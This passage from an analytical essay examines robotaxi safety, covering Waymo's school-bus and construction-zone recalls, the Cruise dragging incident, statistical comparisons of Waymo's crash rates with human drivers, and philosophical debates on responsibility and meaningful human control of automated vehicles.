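OpenLongTail avoids part of this problem by starting from real videos. It estimates how the camera moved, then generates the side and rear views that a robotaxi's other cameras would have recorded. Developers can therefore use ordinary dashcam footage of rare events, which is plentiful. But the generated views include areas that the dashcam didn't record. In a test of how soon a car detects a child at the edge of a van, they could show her too early or leave her out.

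Dash2Sim has to recover three-dimensional positions from a single camera. To find errors, Ghosh and colleagues replay the human driver's path through each scene. The human drove through without incident, so a low score for the replay probably means the reconstruction or the map is wrong. Only 2,201 of 4,244 scenes scored above their threshold of 90. They acknowledge that a scene with a lower score may still be valid, so the check could remove some of the strangest roadworks along with the faulty reconstructions.

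### The school-bus recall

Waymo's trouble with school buses shows what happens after a rare failure is found. On 22 September 2025, one of its cars came out of a side street in Atlanta and met a bus that was letting children off. According to NHTSA, the car stopped, then drove round the front of the bus near the children and along its other side, past the extended stop arm. NPR's *Waymo will recall software after its self-driving cars passed stopped school buses* (2025) reports that a local television station broadcast video of a Waymo driving around a school bus that month. NHTSA opened an investigation on 17 October.

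Waymo described the cause in its *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). Its cars are designed to avoid obstructing priority vehicles, including school buses. A software release dated 20 August changed how the system predicts other road users' intentions. After that, the software sometimes classified a car waiting for a bus as an obstruction, and the car drove on. The avoidance feature had existed for some time without causing this behaviour, so a change to one part of the software had exposed a fault in another.

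The company installed a repair across the fleet between 5 and 17 November and filed the recall on 10 December. It had identified 12 related traffic citations and no collisions. It also pointed out that the cars could still use their sensors to detect and avoid people while passing a bus. But drivers have to stop for school buses because a child may come out too late for anyone to react.

The stated cause may not explain every case. The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Waymo cars ignored stopped school buses in Atlanta. What happens now?* (2025) cites six incidents that the city's schools have reported since May. Any that happened before late August must have had a different cause.

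By late November, Austin's school district had counted 19 incidents in which Waymo cars failed to stop for school buses. In one, a car passed the bus while a student who had just crossed in front of it was still in the road. The district asked Waymo to suspend service during school travel times, from 5:20 to 9:30 a.m. and 3 to 7 p.m., according to KSAT's *Waymo recalls certain models after reports of vehicles not stopping for school* (2025). On 24 November, NHTSA's Tanya Topka (2025), in *School Bus Follow Up Austin*, asked the company whether it had done so and whether it had a fix. Koopman writes that Waymo refused to suspend service.

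Some of the cars in five of Austin's cases may not yet have had the new software, although these cases are often cited as early proof that the repair had failed. Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) places them after Waymo said it had updated the software. But School Bus Fleet's *Waymo Scrutiny Intensifies as NTSB Launches Investigation* (2026) counts them from the date of a letter that Waymo sent on 5 November, when installation had only just begun.

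Later cases are better evidence. By late January, the district had counted 23 violations, and its spokesperson told Education Week (2026) that they had continued after the recall. One was the pass on 12 January that followed a remote agent's wrong answer. It happened at 7:55 a.m., so a suspension during the hours the district had requested would have prevented it.

### Did the repair work?

In early December, less than three weeks after completing the update, Waymo claimed that it had made the cars better than human drivers around school buses. The company had validated the change before installing it but had little time to confirm the result on the road. The 12 citations fell between 25 September and 14 November, or about 1.7 a week. At that rate, the chance of going two weeks without a citation is about 3%, so two such weeks would have been reasonable evidence of some improvement. To show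 that the repair had prevented 90% of cases, Waymo would have needed about 18 weeks without a citation at the same mileage.

On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query (RQ26006) into 2,895 Waymo vehicles to examine whether an earlier remedy was adequate. NHTSA wrote that "a majority of incidents" came after the remedy date, according to Engadget's *NHTSA investigates if Waymo robotaxis are still running school bus stop signs*. Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March 2026, The Straits Times reports.

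NHTSA's finding shows that the repair was incomplete, but the repair may still have reduced incidents. The faulty release was in wide use for about nine weeks before Waymo finished installing the fix, and the fleet was driving about two million miles a week during that time. Nearly a year then passed before the query, and weekly mileage had doubled by February. If NHTSA counted incidents over the whole period, the cars may have driven ten times as far after the repair as before it. In that case, a repair that cut incidents per mile by 80% would still leave twice as many incidents after it as before. The repair would have had to cut the rate by more than 90% for most incidents to fall before it.

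Outsiders can't calculate the actual reduction because the total number of incidents isn't public, as Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026) points out, and neither is the number of school buses that Waymo's cars met. Koopman estimates very roughly that the cars' record was ten times worse than that of human drivers. That is hard to reconcile with Waymo's claim, but neither side has published enough to settle the disagreement.

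Seven months without a citation is encouraging, but that period includes the summer holidays. A citation also requires a camera or a witness, and someone who decides to issue it; the first case in Waymo's recall filing did not lead to one. A better measure would use the fleet's recordings to count every encounter with a stopped school bus and every illegal pass, by month and software version. Someone outside the company should check a sample, because the software that failed to recognise a bus's signals might also leave that bus out of the count.

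### Freeway construction zones

The repair for construction zones followed a similar course, although Waymo withdrew the cars from freeways sooner. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) describes one event on 11 April and five on 19 April in which its cars drove past ramp-closure signs into planned roadworks in Phoenix. The company restricted freeway driving until it had improved how the cars detected and responded to closures.

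On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes with active construction. Waymo restricted freeway driving again the next day, and on 8 June it decided on a recall. The new software recognises construction zones better, gives them more priority over other freeway hazards and slows the car when it may be in one. Freeway service began to return on 25 June, and all the affected cars had the software by 29 June.

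The April repair had dealt with planned closures in one city, and the May failures involved cones in another. The Good-Turing estimate depends on whether these count as one kind of event or two, but the narrower definition probably led the engineers to think they had solved the problem. Before accepting a repair, a reviewer could check whether it is too narrow by changing the original event in several ways, such as keeping the roadworks but removing the sign, moving the cones to the next lane, or leaving the closure off the map.

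In *A Third Strike for Waymo on Failed Quick Fixes*, Koopman counts Waymo's response to the construction events as its third failed quick fix, after those for school buses and flooded roads. In the flooding case, Waymo's cars might slow but not stop for deep water on faster roads, according to its *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026). Koopman thinks the company should have stood down after the first construction event on 11 April, and asks why anyone should trust the next quick fix. He also speculates that end-to-end learning may make such repairs harder.

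According to Waymo's filings, a car passed a school bus to avoid obstructing another vehicle, and cars entered roadworks partly to avoid other hazards. In both cases, one sensible aim overrode another. A system with 20 such aims has 190 pairs that could conflict, and each pair may conflict only in unusual conditions. Testing each aim separately would miss these conflicts. They are also a reason to expect many kinds of rare failure even on roads where every object is familiar.

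Repeated entries into construction zones led to California's freeway ban in November. If some of those entries came after the June repair, Waymo's full recall remedy was inadequate, as its first quick fix had been. The ban protects road workers while engineers find out whether the repair worked, and it doesn't depend on the software recognising cones.

### Cruise and the seconds after impact

A rare event can also begin after a collision that developers have prepared for. On the night of 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise robotaxi. The robotaxi braked but ran over her before stopping. It then started moving again and dragged her about 20 feet.

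Exponent, an engineering firm that reviewed the crash for Cruise, found that the system had mistaken the collision for an impact on the car's side. It therefore followed Cruise's procedure for a minor side collision, which was to pull the car out of traffic. This would have been sensible if the system had identified the collision correctly. A camera could see the woman's legs, and the system briefly detected them but did not classify or track them. Exponent concluded that an attentive human would have known that some sort of impact had occurred and would not have driven on without investigating.

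Cruise recalled 950 vehicles the following month and changed the software so that a car would stay where it was after such a collision. The company estimated that, without the change, a similar crash with a risk of serious injury could happen once in every 10 million to 100 million miles. Someone who drives 12,000 miles a year would take at least 800 years to cover that distance. A fleet driving four million miles a week would take between two and a half weeks and six months.

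Tests that simulate a child running into the road should continue after the car hits the dummy. Engineers should leave the dummy under the bumper, beside a wheel or out of every camera's view, and check that the car stays still. If the car cannot reliably locate the child, it should not move until a person has looked, even if it is blocking the road.

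## Reading the crash record

The crash record also covers dangers that nobody thought to include in tests and simulations, so a regulator will want to know whether driverless cars have injured fewer people than human drivers would have over the same distance. Among American operators, only Waymo has driven far enough and published enough about its mileage for anyone to attempt a proper comparison.

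### From crash reports to a comparison

Operators must report crashes to NHTSA under a standing order, which until June 2025 covered almost any contact. Most data on human drivers' crashes come from police reports, and people often don't call the police about a dented bumper. In 41% of the collisions that Waymo reported with other vehicles or objects, no vehicle's speed changed by as much as 1 mph. A raw count of Waymo's crashes therefore can't be compared with a raw count of human drivers' crashes.

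Waymo describes its own method on its safety data page. It comes down to five steps:

1. Count the miles. By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in Phoenix, Los Angeles, Austin, Atlanta and the San Francisco Bay Area.
2. Find comparable human driving. Waymo uses police crash records and mileage estimates for passenger vehicles in the same areas, leaves out freeways, and gives more weight to the districts where its cars drive most. The choice of place matters a great deal, since the human benchmark for injury crashes is 6.71 per million miles in San Francisco and 1.95 in Phoenix.
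3. Match the definition of a crash. Waymo concentrates on crashes in which someone reported an injury or an airbag went off, because both sets of records cover these fairly well.
4. Count vehicles on both sides. When two human drivers collide, there is one crash but two crashed vehicles, each with its own mileage. American police recorded about 1.9 crashes per million miles in 2022, but 3.3 crashed vehicles. Anyone who compared Waymo's crashed vehicles with the lower figure would make the company look almost twice as bad as it should.
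5. Allow for crashes that people don't report. According to a federal estimate, the police never hear about 32% of injury crashes. If so, the true number is 1/0.68, or about 1.47, times the police figure.

Waymo makes the last correction only for injury crashes in general, not for crashes with serious injuries or airbag deployments. It can't adjust for the time of day, because the human mileage data are annual averages. Crash rates are higher late at night, so if robotaxis do more of their driving then, the comparison makes Waymo look worse than it should.

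### The newest figures

Over those 271.3 million miles, Waymo's cars were in about 183 crashes with a reported injury, compared with about 1,024 expected from human drivers. These totals and the ones below include crashes that were entirely someone else's fault.

| Injury crashes | Expected from human drivers | Waymo | Reduction | 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All types | 1,024 | 183 | 82% | 79% to 85% |
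| Vehicles at intersections | 404 | 15 | 96% | 94% to 98% |
| One vehicle running into the back of another | 169 | 88 | 48% | 36% to 58% |
| Single vehicle | 72 | 2 | 97% | 90% to over 99% |
| Pedestrian | 93 | 7 | 93% | 84% to 97% |
| Cyclist | 65 | 9 | 86% | 74% to 94% |
| Motorcyclist | 43 | 8 | 82% | 63% to 92% |

(The ranges are approximate and treat the human figure as exact.)

Intersections account for almost half of the overall improvement. A car that never runs a red light or misjudges a turn will do well there without having to anticipate a hidden child. Rear-end collisions make up almost half of Waymo's remaining injury crashes, and in most of these another driver probably ran into the Waymo.

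Three crashes caused serious injury or death, 95% fewer than the roughly 58 expected. Crashes that set off an airbag in any vehicle fell by 82%.

Waymo's peer-reviewed studies found much the same at lower mileages. The first covered 7.1 million miles and reported 80% fewer injury crashes. The second, in *Traffic Injury Prevention*, covered 56.7 million miles and reported reductions of 92% for pedestrians and 82% for both cyclists and motorcyclists. Waymo employees conducted the studies, but the company publishes the underlying crash list and mileage so others can repeat the calculation.

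Insurance claims are a different source of evidence because they don't depend on police reports. In a 25-million-mile study by the reinsurer Swiss Re with Waymo, Waymo's cars had 92% fewer injury claims than the general driving population. Compared with drivers of recent models, which have better safety equipment, the reduction was 90%.

Waymo claimed more than its data support when it announced in September 2026 that "at least 841 people" had avoided injury. It assumed that each of the estimated 841 avoided crashes would have hurt at least one person, but 841 is a central estimate rather than a minimum. Without the correction for unreported crashes, the estimate would be about 513.

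### How sure can anyone be about seven crashes?

Waymo reports 87 fewer pedestrian injury crashes than expected with human drivers, a reduction of 93%. Its own breakdown gives 93 expected crashes for human drivers and seven for Waymo, a difference of 86 rather than 87, presumably because of rounding. The Santa Monica collision fits the definition and the dates, so it is probably one of the seven.

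Seven is a small number, and with different luck the same fleet might have had four or eleven. Suppose that a fleet this safe would average m crashes over this distance. The Poisson distribution, which describes counts of rare, independent events, gives the probability of exactly k crashes as:

P(k) = e⁻ᵐmᵏ/k!

The upper limit for m is 14.4, the value at which seven or fewer crashes would happen only 2.5% of the time. The lower limit is 2.8, the value at which seven or more would happen only 2.5% of the time. Dividing both limits by 93 shows that Waymo's true rate is probably between 3% and 16% of the human benchmark, a reduction of 84% to 97%.

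An earlier Waymo edition, covering 127 million miles, gave a 92% reduction in pedestrian crashes, from an expected 51 to four. The same calculation gives a range of 80% to 98% for that reduction. Doubling the mileage has narrowed the range a little and barely changed the estimate.

But this interval accounts only for chance, and the expected number of 93 could itself be wrong. Without the correction for unreported crashes, the expected number falls to about 63 and the reduction falls slightly, to 89%. The choice of streets affects the result more.

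### An independent count

The most useful outside check comes from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety. In the preprint *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) read operators' accounts of 736 crashes and asked whether a reasonable person would have reported each one to the police, rather than adding an estimate of unreported crashes to the human total. They answered yes or maybe for only 22%.

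This left 64 crashes in about 50 million driverless Waymo miles from 2021 to 2024. The crash rate was 68% lower (range 60% to 75%) than for human drivers in the same urban areas, and the injury crash rate was 81% lower. Waymo's cars ran into the back of another vehicle 91% less often. They were hit from behind 40% less often, although the range for that figure is from 65% less to 3% more.

The study is inconclusive for pedestrians. It includes one Waymo crash, compared with about four expected at the human rate, so Waymo's true rate could be anywhere from 97% below the human rate to 69% above it. For cyclists, it includes three crashes, compared with an expected two or three.

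The study also shows how much the comparison depends on the benchmark. Its human drivers hit a pedestrian about 0.08 times per million miles, while Waymo's benchmark is 0.34, about four times as high. The correction for unreported crashes explains some of the difference. Location probably explains most of the rest, because Teoh and colleagues averaged over whole urban areas, including suburbs, while Waymo gives more weight to the busy districts where its cars drive. Waymo's choice seems better in principle, since a robotaxi in central San Francisco passes far more pedestrians than a suburban commuter does.

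At the lower rate, human drivers would be expected to have about 23 pedestrian crashes over 271.3 million miles. Waymo's seven would be a reduction of 69%, with a range of 37% to 88%. This comparison is harsh on Waymo, because its seven crashes may include injuries that many people would never report. The evidence that Waymo's cars injure fewer pedestrians than the average driver is therefore good, but the 93% figure depends on a benchmark that could reasonably be much lower.

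### Empty cars and operators' own accounts

About half of the driverless Waymos in the institute's crash data had nobody inside. An empty car has no passengers to injure, which lowers the injury rate even if the driving is no better.

Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, estimated the size of this effect across operators. Among the more serious driverless crashes, 28% involved an injury, compared with 66% of similar human crashes. When Jang counted only occupied driverless cars, the share rose to 44%, so empty cars accounted for about 42% of the gap. Waymo replies that airbags go off whether or not anyone is aboard, and that airbag crashes have fallen by about as much as injury crashes, which is a good answer. The effect also has little bearing on pedestrians, because an empty car can hit them as easily as an occupied one.

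Jang's preprint compares the mix of crash types, not their frequency, so it doesn't need mileage data. Single-vehicle crashes and crashes in which one vehicle turns across another's path each made up a much smaller share of driverless crashes than of human ones. These findings are consistent with Waymo's results, but the mix of crash types can't show whether a fleet crashes more or less often.

Jang also found a problem with relying on operators' written accounts. A language model read the accounts to determine which vehicle had struck the other. Coded data on where the vehicles touched showed that the automated car had struck the other vehicle in 26 crashes, but the model identified only seven of them. It tended to follow the operators' framing. Human readers may resist this better, but Teoh and colleagues used the same kind of text to judge who had contributed to a crash.

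Some academic results are less favourable. Jang describes a 2024 study by Abdel-Aty and Ding that matched 2,100 crashes of automated and driver-assisted vehicles with about 35,000 crashes of human-driven ones. Automated vehicles were less likely to crash in most conditions, but about five times more likely at dawn or dusk and twice as likely when turning. The study mixes driverless cars with cars supervised by a person, so it is weak evidence about Waymo. The dawn and dusk result is still a reason for reviewers to ask for results broken down by lighting, especially since children walk to school early in the morning.

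### Los Angeles, and the fall in reported crashes

The Los Angeles Times' *L.A. now has more driverless cars, involved in more crashes* (2026) reviewed federal crash reports for Los Angeles County. Waymo reported 69 crashes there in 2024, 219 in 2025 and 186 in 2026 by early October. The increase mostly reflects a larger fleet. More than 80% of the 2026 crashes caused no apparent injury, and in 82 of them the Waymo was standing still.

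The newspaper also reports that Waymo's crash rate fell from about 57 per million miles in 2023 to under six this year. Much of this drop may be due to a rule change in June 2025, when NHTSA raised the threshold for reporting property damage and many minor scrapes stopped being counted. If the 2023 figures had left out the 78% of crashes that Teoh and colleagues considered too minor for the police, the rate would have been about 13. A fall from 13 to under six would still be a real improvement, but much smaller than the tenfold drop in the published rates.

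Matthew Raifman of the University of California, Berkeley, who built the database the newspaper used, thinks automated vehicles are "likely quite safer" than human drivers in most conditions, but only where companies now operate them, which is mostly in places with mild weather. William Riggs of the University of San Francisco says the best systems have fewer collisions than people do, but nobody can yet say this of the industry as a whole.

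### Tesla, Zoox and Chinese operators

Riggs' caution is justified because the other operators have not published the data needed for the comparison. Zoox has had 18 crashes in California this year, according to the Los Angeles Times. That would be a high rate over one million miles but a low one over ten million.

Tesla's record is even harder to judge. Its Cybercab began service in Austin only in September 2026, and federal regulators are investigating whether Tesla certified the vehicle properly. Elon Musk said Tesla was keeping its robotaxis off the road after 11 p.m. while it worked on how to avoid hitting pets that are hard to see at night. The limit is sensible, but a reviewer would also want to know how well the cars detect a small child in dark clothing at 10 p.m., when they are still operating.

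Chinese companies such as Baidu run large robotaxi services at home, where NHTSA's reporting order doesn't apply. None of the comparisons above includes them.

Waymo's results can't substitute for any of these. *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (2024) compared early driverless services in San Francisco with human ride-hail drivers and found that Cruise had a higher crash rate than Waymo in the same city. A regulator who had approved Cruise based on Waymo's figures would have made a mistake.

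### Deaths

Deaths are so rare that even a record without any proves little until the mileage is large. After n miles without a death, the 95% upper limit on the true rate is about 3/n deaths per mile, the same limit as for remote agents' errors. Statisticians call this the rule of three. It holds because, at a true rate of r deaths per mile, the probability of no deaths in n miles is e⁻ʳⁿ, which drops below 5% once rn passes about 3.

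In *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report for the RAND Corporation, Kalra and Paddock applied this reasoning to the American average of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. Dividing 3 by that rate gives 275 million miles, the distance a fleet would have to drive without a death just to show that it is no worse than human drivers. A hundred test cars running day and night at 25 mph would need about 12 and a half years to cover it. The researchers concluded that test driving alone could not show that the cars were safe before they went on sale.

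Others have disputed the details. The website Driverless Future argues that the calculation should use fatal crashes instead of deaths, which gives 291 million miles. Young (2020), in *Automated Driving System Safety*, argues that millions of miles are typically enough, but arrives at 1.9 billion for Sweden, because fatal crashes are already very rare there and a fleet needs more miles to prove that it matches safer drivers.

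Commercial service has made these distances easier to reach. At four million miles a week, Waymo covers 275 million miles in about 16 months. But that distance is enough only if nobody dies. One death raises the requirement to about 435 million miles, and two raise it to about 580 million.

People have died in crashes involving Waymos. Infobae's *Waymo triplicó los choques de sus robotaxis en Los Ángeles* (2026) reports that in January 2025, a human driver in a Tesla caused a pile-up in San Francisco that included an empty Waymo and killed a 27-year-old man. Later that year, a motorcyclist in Arizona died after hitting a Waymo and falling into the road. In August 2026, a Waymo was involved in a crash that killed a pedestrian in Dallas. According to the Los Angeles Times, the Waymo did not appear to be at fault in any of the three crashes.

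Waymo says it hasn't driven enough to report deaths separately, and a rough calculation supports this. The human drivers in the institute's study were in about 2.2 fatal crashes per 100 million miles, whether or not they were to blame. At that rate, Waymo would have been in about six over its 271.3 million miles. Press reports suggest it was in two, excluding the Dallas crash, which happened after June and outside the five areas. If Waymo were as dangerous as the average driver, the chance of two or fewer would be about 6%. This is encouraging, but it narrowly misses the usual 5% standard, and a benchmark weighted to Waymo's own streets could raise or lower that figure.

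Serious injuries give firmer evidence because they are more common. In Los Angeles, Waymo had no crashes with a serious or fatal injury in 67 million miles, while human drivers would be expected to have 11 over the same distance. By the rule of three, Waymo's true rate there is probably no more than 3/11 of the human rate, a reduction of at least 73%.

### What the average leaves out

Waymo's published results don't separate children from adults, or streets near schools from other streets. Even if they did, the numbers would be tiny. If children account for a tenth of pedestrian injury crashes, which is only a guess, human drivers would have injured a child in about nine crashes over Waymo's mileage. If the girl in Santa Monica was the only child in Waymo's seven pedestrian injury crashes, the reduction could be from 40% to over 99%. For children near a school at drop-off time, the expected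 number might be about one, and Waymo has had at least one, which would be evidence of neither an improvement nor a problem.

The fleet would need to drive several times its present mileage before a separate crash figure for school streets was of much use, and by then the software would have changed many times. The tests of approach speed suggested earlier could produce thousands of observations in a single school term.

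Crash data also leave out near misses. *Father Says Waymo Car Nearly Hit Toddler Who Fell In Noe Valley* (Maxwell, 2026) relays a father's account from the San Francisco Chronicle. On 28 August 2026, Ben Fisher was crossing Sanchez Street in San Francisco with his two-year-old daughter when she fell. A Waymo that had been waiting at a stop sign began to move into the intersection as she stumbled. Fisher rushed forward with her stroller to put himself between her and the car, which stopped about 13 feet away. He believes she could easily have been killed.

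According to Waymo, the car had picked up both of them on its sensors and was already stationary when Fisher moved the stroller into its path. Fisher agrees that the car seemed to have detected them, and says it signaled that it was yielding, but he didn't wait to find out whether it would stop.

The 13 feet is consistent with either account. The car's records should show when it began braking to within a fraction of a second, and therefore whether it braked for the girl or for the stroller. Waymo could release the speed and braking data with the video blurred. Because the car touched nobody, the event isn't counted in any of the injury figures above. To measure near misses, an operator could count every time a car came within, say, one second of hitting a pedestrian, and have an outsider check a sample.

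### A good average and an avoidable crash

The human benchmark includes people who are drunk, texting or speeding. Teoh and colleagues point out that it describes how people actually drive, not how well they could, and that a lower crash rate doesn't make a fleet "safe". Reference driver models are meant to show how well a person could have driven in a single crash. But the crash rate of careful, sober drivers can't be calculated directly, because nobody knows how many miles they drive.

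Even at the upper limit of 14.4 pedestrian crashes, Waymo would match a driver who injured pedestrians about one-sixth as often as Waymo's benchmark. On the institute's lower benchmark, the same limit would match a driver only 1.6 times better than average. A careful driver could plausibly fall between the two, so these figures don't settle whether Waymo's cars are safer for pedestrians than a careful driver.

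A low average also cannot show that a particular crash was unavoidable. If human drivers would have injured 93 pedestrians and Waymo injured seven, the fleet may have prevented many injuries and still have approached one of those seven pedestrians too fast. Waymo says that its safety data are not meant to establish what level of safety is reasonable.

Seven crashes are few enough for investigators to examine individually. They could ask what a careful driver would have noticed before each crash, how fast the Waymo was going, and whether it could have stopped in time if it had been going 5 mph slower. If it could have in four of the seven, a lower approach speed could cut the already low crash rate by more than half.

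## Deciding which responsibilities stay with people

If investigators found that one of those seven pedestrians would have escaped injury at a lower speed, somebody would still have to decide who was at fault for the speed. Engineers wrote and trained the software, others prepared the map, and managers decided to run the service on that street at that hour. Some philosophers see this as a reason to keep a person in charge even if the machine brakes better, while others reply that keeping people in charge leads to more deaths.

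### Who answers for a speed that nobody chose

Andreas Matthias named the problem in "The Responsibility Gap" (2004). He argued that a person is responsible for what a machine does only if she can know how it will behave and has some control over it. A machine that learns from experience may behave in ways its makers could not have predicted. If it then hurts someone, it is unfair to blame the makers, and blaming the machine itself would serve no purpose. Matthias concluded that society must either do without such machines or accept some harms for which nobody can fairly be blamed.

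Robert Sparrow applied a similar argument to autonomous weapons in "Killer Robots" (2007). He argues that there may be nobody to hold responsible when such a weapon kills someone, because the programmer may have warned that it could pick unexpected targets, the officer who sent it did not control its choice, and a machine cannot be meaningfully punished. Sparrow thinks a war can be fought justly only if someone can be held responsible for each death, so he concludes that using such weapons would be wrong.

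The argument is weaker for robotaxis. Operators generally train and test a new version of the software before installing it, so the software in the car that drove down 24th Street was fixed before the trip began. Waymo's engineers may not have been able to predict that the car would be going 17 mph beside that queue, but they could have measured how fast their cars pass schools at drop-off time, and failing to do so would be an ordinary human omission.

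A responsibility gap is more plausible when a software change has an unexpected side effect, as happened before Waymo's school-bus recall. It would be harsh to blame the engineers who changed the prediction software in August 2025 for the first illegal pass on 22 September. But according to Waymo's recall report, its Field Safety Committee knew enough by 30 October to order a repair outside the normal release schedule. Anyone who kept the cars running near school buses after that knew the cars might pass them illegally. The gap lasts only while people have good reason not to know about the fault, and good monitoring shortens that time.

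Sven Nyholm (2018) makes a more general reply in "Attributing Agency to Automated Systems". He imagines an adult and a child who rob a bank together. The child does some of the robbing, but we hold the adult responsible because the adult started it and supervises. Nyholm thinks that automated cars likewise act in a collaboration in which people set the goals and can change how the machine behaves. His account fits robotaxis well, because one company typically owns the cars, monitors them and updates their software. It is harder to apply to a privately owned car, where the owner chooses the trip and the manufacturer controls the software.

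Alexander Hevelke and Julian Nida-Rümelin (2015) suggest that users of automated cars pay for crashes collectively and in advance, through a tax or compulsory insurance. They reason that every user imposes a small risk on others, and it is largely luck whose car hits somebody. This need not be expensive. Assuming, for illustration, a payment of $1 million for each of Waymo's seven pedestrian injury crashes, the cost would be about 2.6 cents a mile.

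Insurance can pay a child's medical bills without anyone explaining why the car was going 17 mph. Her parents may want that explanation more than the money, and only the company can provide it. It also seems odd to hold users responsible when the Santa Monica car was empty.

### Braking for a reason

Duncan Purves, Ryan Jenkins and Bradley Strawser (2015) raise a different worry that would remain even if somebody always answered for the result. They argue that no list of rules can capture moral judgement, so a machine that follows rules cannot exercise it. They add that even a machine that always did the right thing would not be doing it for the right reasons. One of their examples is a racist who joins a just war so that he can kill people he hates. Even if he attacked only legitimate targets, we would be uneasy about sending him.

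Their subject was also weapons, and the argument has little force in the last second before a collision, when a human driver who brakes for a child is reacting and has no time to weigh moral reasons. It applies better earlier, when a driver approaching a school may slow down because she cares about the children. But suppose one driver passes the school at 11 mph out of concern and another does so because she fears a fine. Nobody would ban the second driver, and a child who ran out would be equally safe with either.

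Motives matter in practice because they affect what people do in situations that no rule covers. A driver who cares about children may notice that a crossing guard looks flustered and stop, even if nothing requires her to. But this is a prediction about behaviour, so engineers can test whether a machine does equally well. The claim about rules deserves more weight. It is a good reason to doubt that any rulebook will cover every school street, but officials can still set a low speed limit for the obvious ones.

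### Tracking and tracing

Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven (2018) set out two conditions for "meaningful human control" over an autonomous system, adapted from John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza's theory of moral responsibility. Neither condition requires a person to be at the controls.

The tracking condition requires the system to respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and deploy it, and to the relevant facts about its surroundings. If those reasons or facts change, its behaviour should change too. In Santa Monica, the school-zone speed limit rose from 15 to 25 mph about 40 feet before the collision, but the reason for the lower limit, that children might be nearby, still applied past the sign. A car that speeds up as soon as it passes the sign is responding to the sign rather than to the reason for the lower limit. To satisfy the condition, it would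 have to stay slow until it had left the area where children might be.

The school-bus fault was a clearer failure. Cars pulled away from stopped buses to avoid blocking them, which no parent, bus driver or Waymo engineer would have wanted.

The tracing condition requires at least one person involved in designing or operating the system to understand what it can do and accept that others may rightly blame her for what it does. Waymo has people who are formally accountable for its system. Its recall report describes decisions by a Field Safety Committee and a Safety Board, and its safety director signed the reply to NHTSA about Santa Monica. But the recall report doesn't identify who approved the faulty August release, and there is no public record of whether anyone at the company knew how fast its cars usually passed schools.

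The person accountable for how a car behaves can easily be someone who doesn't understand it. An engineer may understand the prediction software without knowing how it behaves near a bus, while a director takes responsibility for the whole fleet without understanding either. A regulator could check for this by asking the company who approved its cars' speed past schools, and then asking that person what the speed is. If the person can't say, the company fails the tracing condition, however senior that person is.

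The theory is less helpful when reasons conflict. A passenger late for work has a reason to want the car to go 25 mph, while a parent at the kerb has a reason to want 10. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven explain why the car should respond to the relevant reasons, but somebody still has to decide how much each reason counts.

### The cost of keeping people at the wheel

Sparrow takes nearly the opposite position on cars from the one he takes on weapons. He and Mark Howard argue in "When Human Beings Are Like Drunk Robots" (2017) that it is wrong to sell driverless cars while they are more dangerous than human drivers. They think human driving should become illegal once driverless cars pose less risk to third parties, because a person at the wheel would then be like a robot that performs as badly as a drunk driver. They also reject human supervision as a compromise, since they expect ordinary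 people to supervise badly.

In *The Enemy of Good* (2017), a RAND report, Nidhi Kalra and David Groves compared allowing automated cars when they are 10% safer than the average driver with waiting until they are 75% or 90% safer. Across 500 possible futures, waiting never saved more lives in the long run, and in some it led to more than half a million additional deaths.

A much simpler model shows why that result is hard to avoid. Suppose human drivers kill 100 people a year in some region, and automated cars could replace all of them immediately. The cars are 10% safer in the first year and improve steadily to 75% safer in the tenth. Introducing them immediately prevents about 425 deaths over the ten years, while waiting until they are 75% safer prevents none in that time. Even if a scandal took the cars off the road from the third year through the seventh, early introduction would prevent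 about 230 deaths. Waiting would save more lives only if the scandal also delayed the 75% safer cars by more than three years beyond the tenth year.

Koopman thinks such a backlash is a real danger. In his essay on the Santa Monica crash, he writes that a first death that was clearly the car's fault could threaten Waymo's existence and perhaps the whole industry's. If he is right, caution near schools may save more lives in the long run than it loses, though nobody has good evidence about how long a backlash would last.

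The argument also assumes that each automated mile replaces a mile of human driving, but robotaxis drive some miles empty between passengers. If half a robotaxi's miles were empty and its passengers would otherwise have driven themselves, it would drive two miles for every human-driven mile it replaced. Waymo's cars have had 82% fewer injury crashes per mile than the human benchmark. In that case, the reduction per trip would be about 64%, which is still large enough to support the argument.

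The safety argument for automated driving is weaker for a particular street than for the average one. The crash record gives good evidence of fewer injuries overall but almost none about children at drop-off time. Operators can also slow their cars or avoid a few streets while keeping the rest of the service. Driving 200 metres at 11 mph instead of 17 adds 14 seconds to a trip, a tiny loss compared with delaying the technology for years.

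*Better Than Whom?* (2026), from the transport newsletter *Changing Lanes*, prefers to compare robotaxis with professional drivers, because a bus driver who hits a pupil near a school is judged more harshly than an ordinary motorist would be. It accepts that a higher standard may delay deployment and that the delay harms people. But it argues that judging systems only by lives saved would justify any system that beats the average, "regardless of how it behaves around children".

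The newsletter itself raises serious worries about a professional standard. If regulators define reasonable caution only after a crash, they can always say that the car should have been slower, and operators may then avoid any street where they might have to defend themselves. The newsletter proposes writing strict rules in advance for obvious places such as school zones. Elsewhere, operators would disclose what the system perceived and did, and regulators would commit to not treating every bad outcome as proof of fault.

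### The prosecution in Tempe

The legal aftermath of the Tempe crash shows what can happen when nobody answers these questions first. Within two weeks of the crash, Uber settled with relatives of the woman its test car had killed. In March 2019, an Arizona county attorney announced that she had found no basis for criminal charges against the company. A grand jury charged the car's operator with negligent homicide in 2020. She pleaded guilty to the lesser offence of endangerment in July 2023, and a judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation.

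The anthropologist Madeleine Elish calls someone in this position a "moral crumple zone", a person with limited control who takes the blame for a system's failure, much as the front of a car absorbs the force of a crash. The term only partly fits the operator. She had been streaming a television show, and an attentive driver could have avoided the collision, so prosecuting her was defensible.

But the operator had only a few seconds to prevent the crash, while Uber's managers and engineers had months to reconsider their decisions about braking, crew size and checks on operators. No criminal court examined those decisions. Under the tracing condition, Uber had someone to take the blame but had not made sure that she could do the job.

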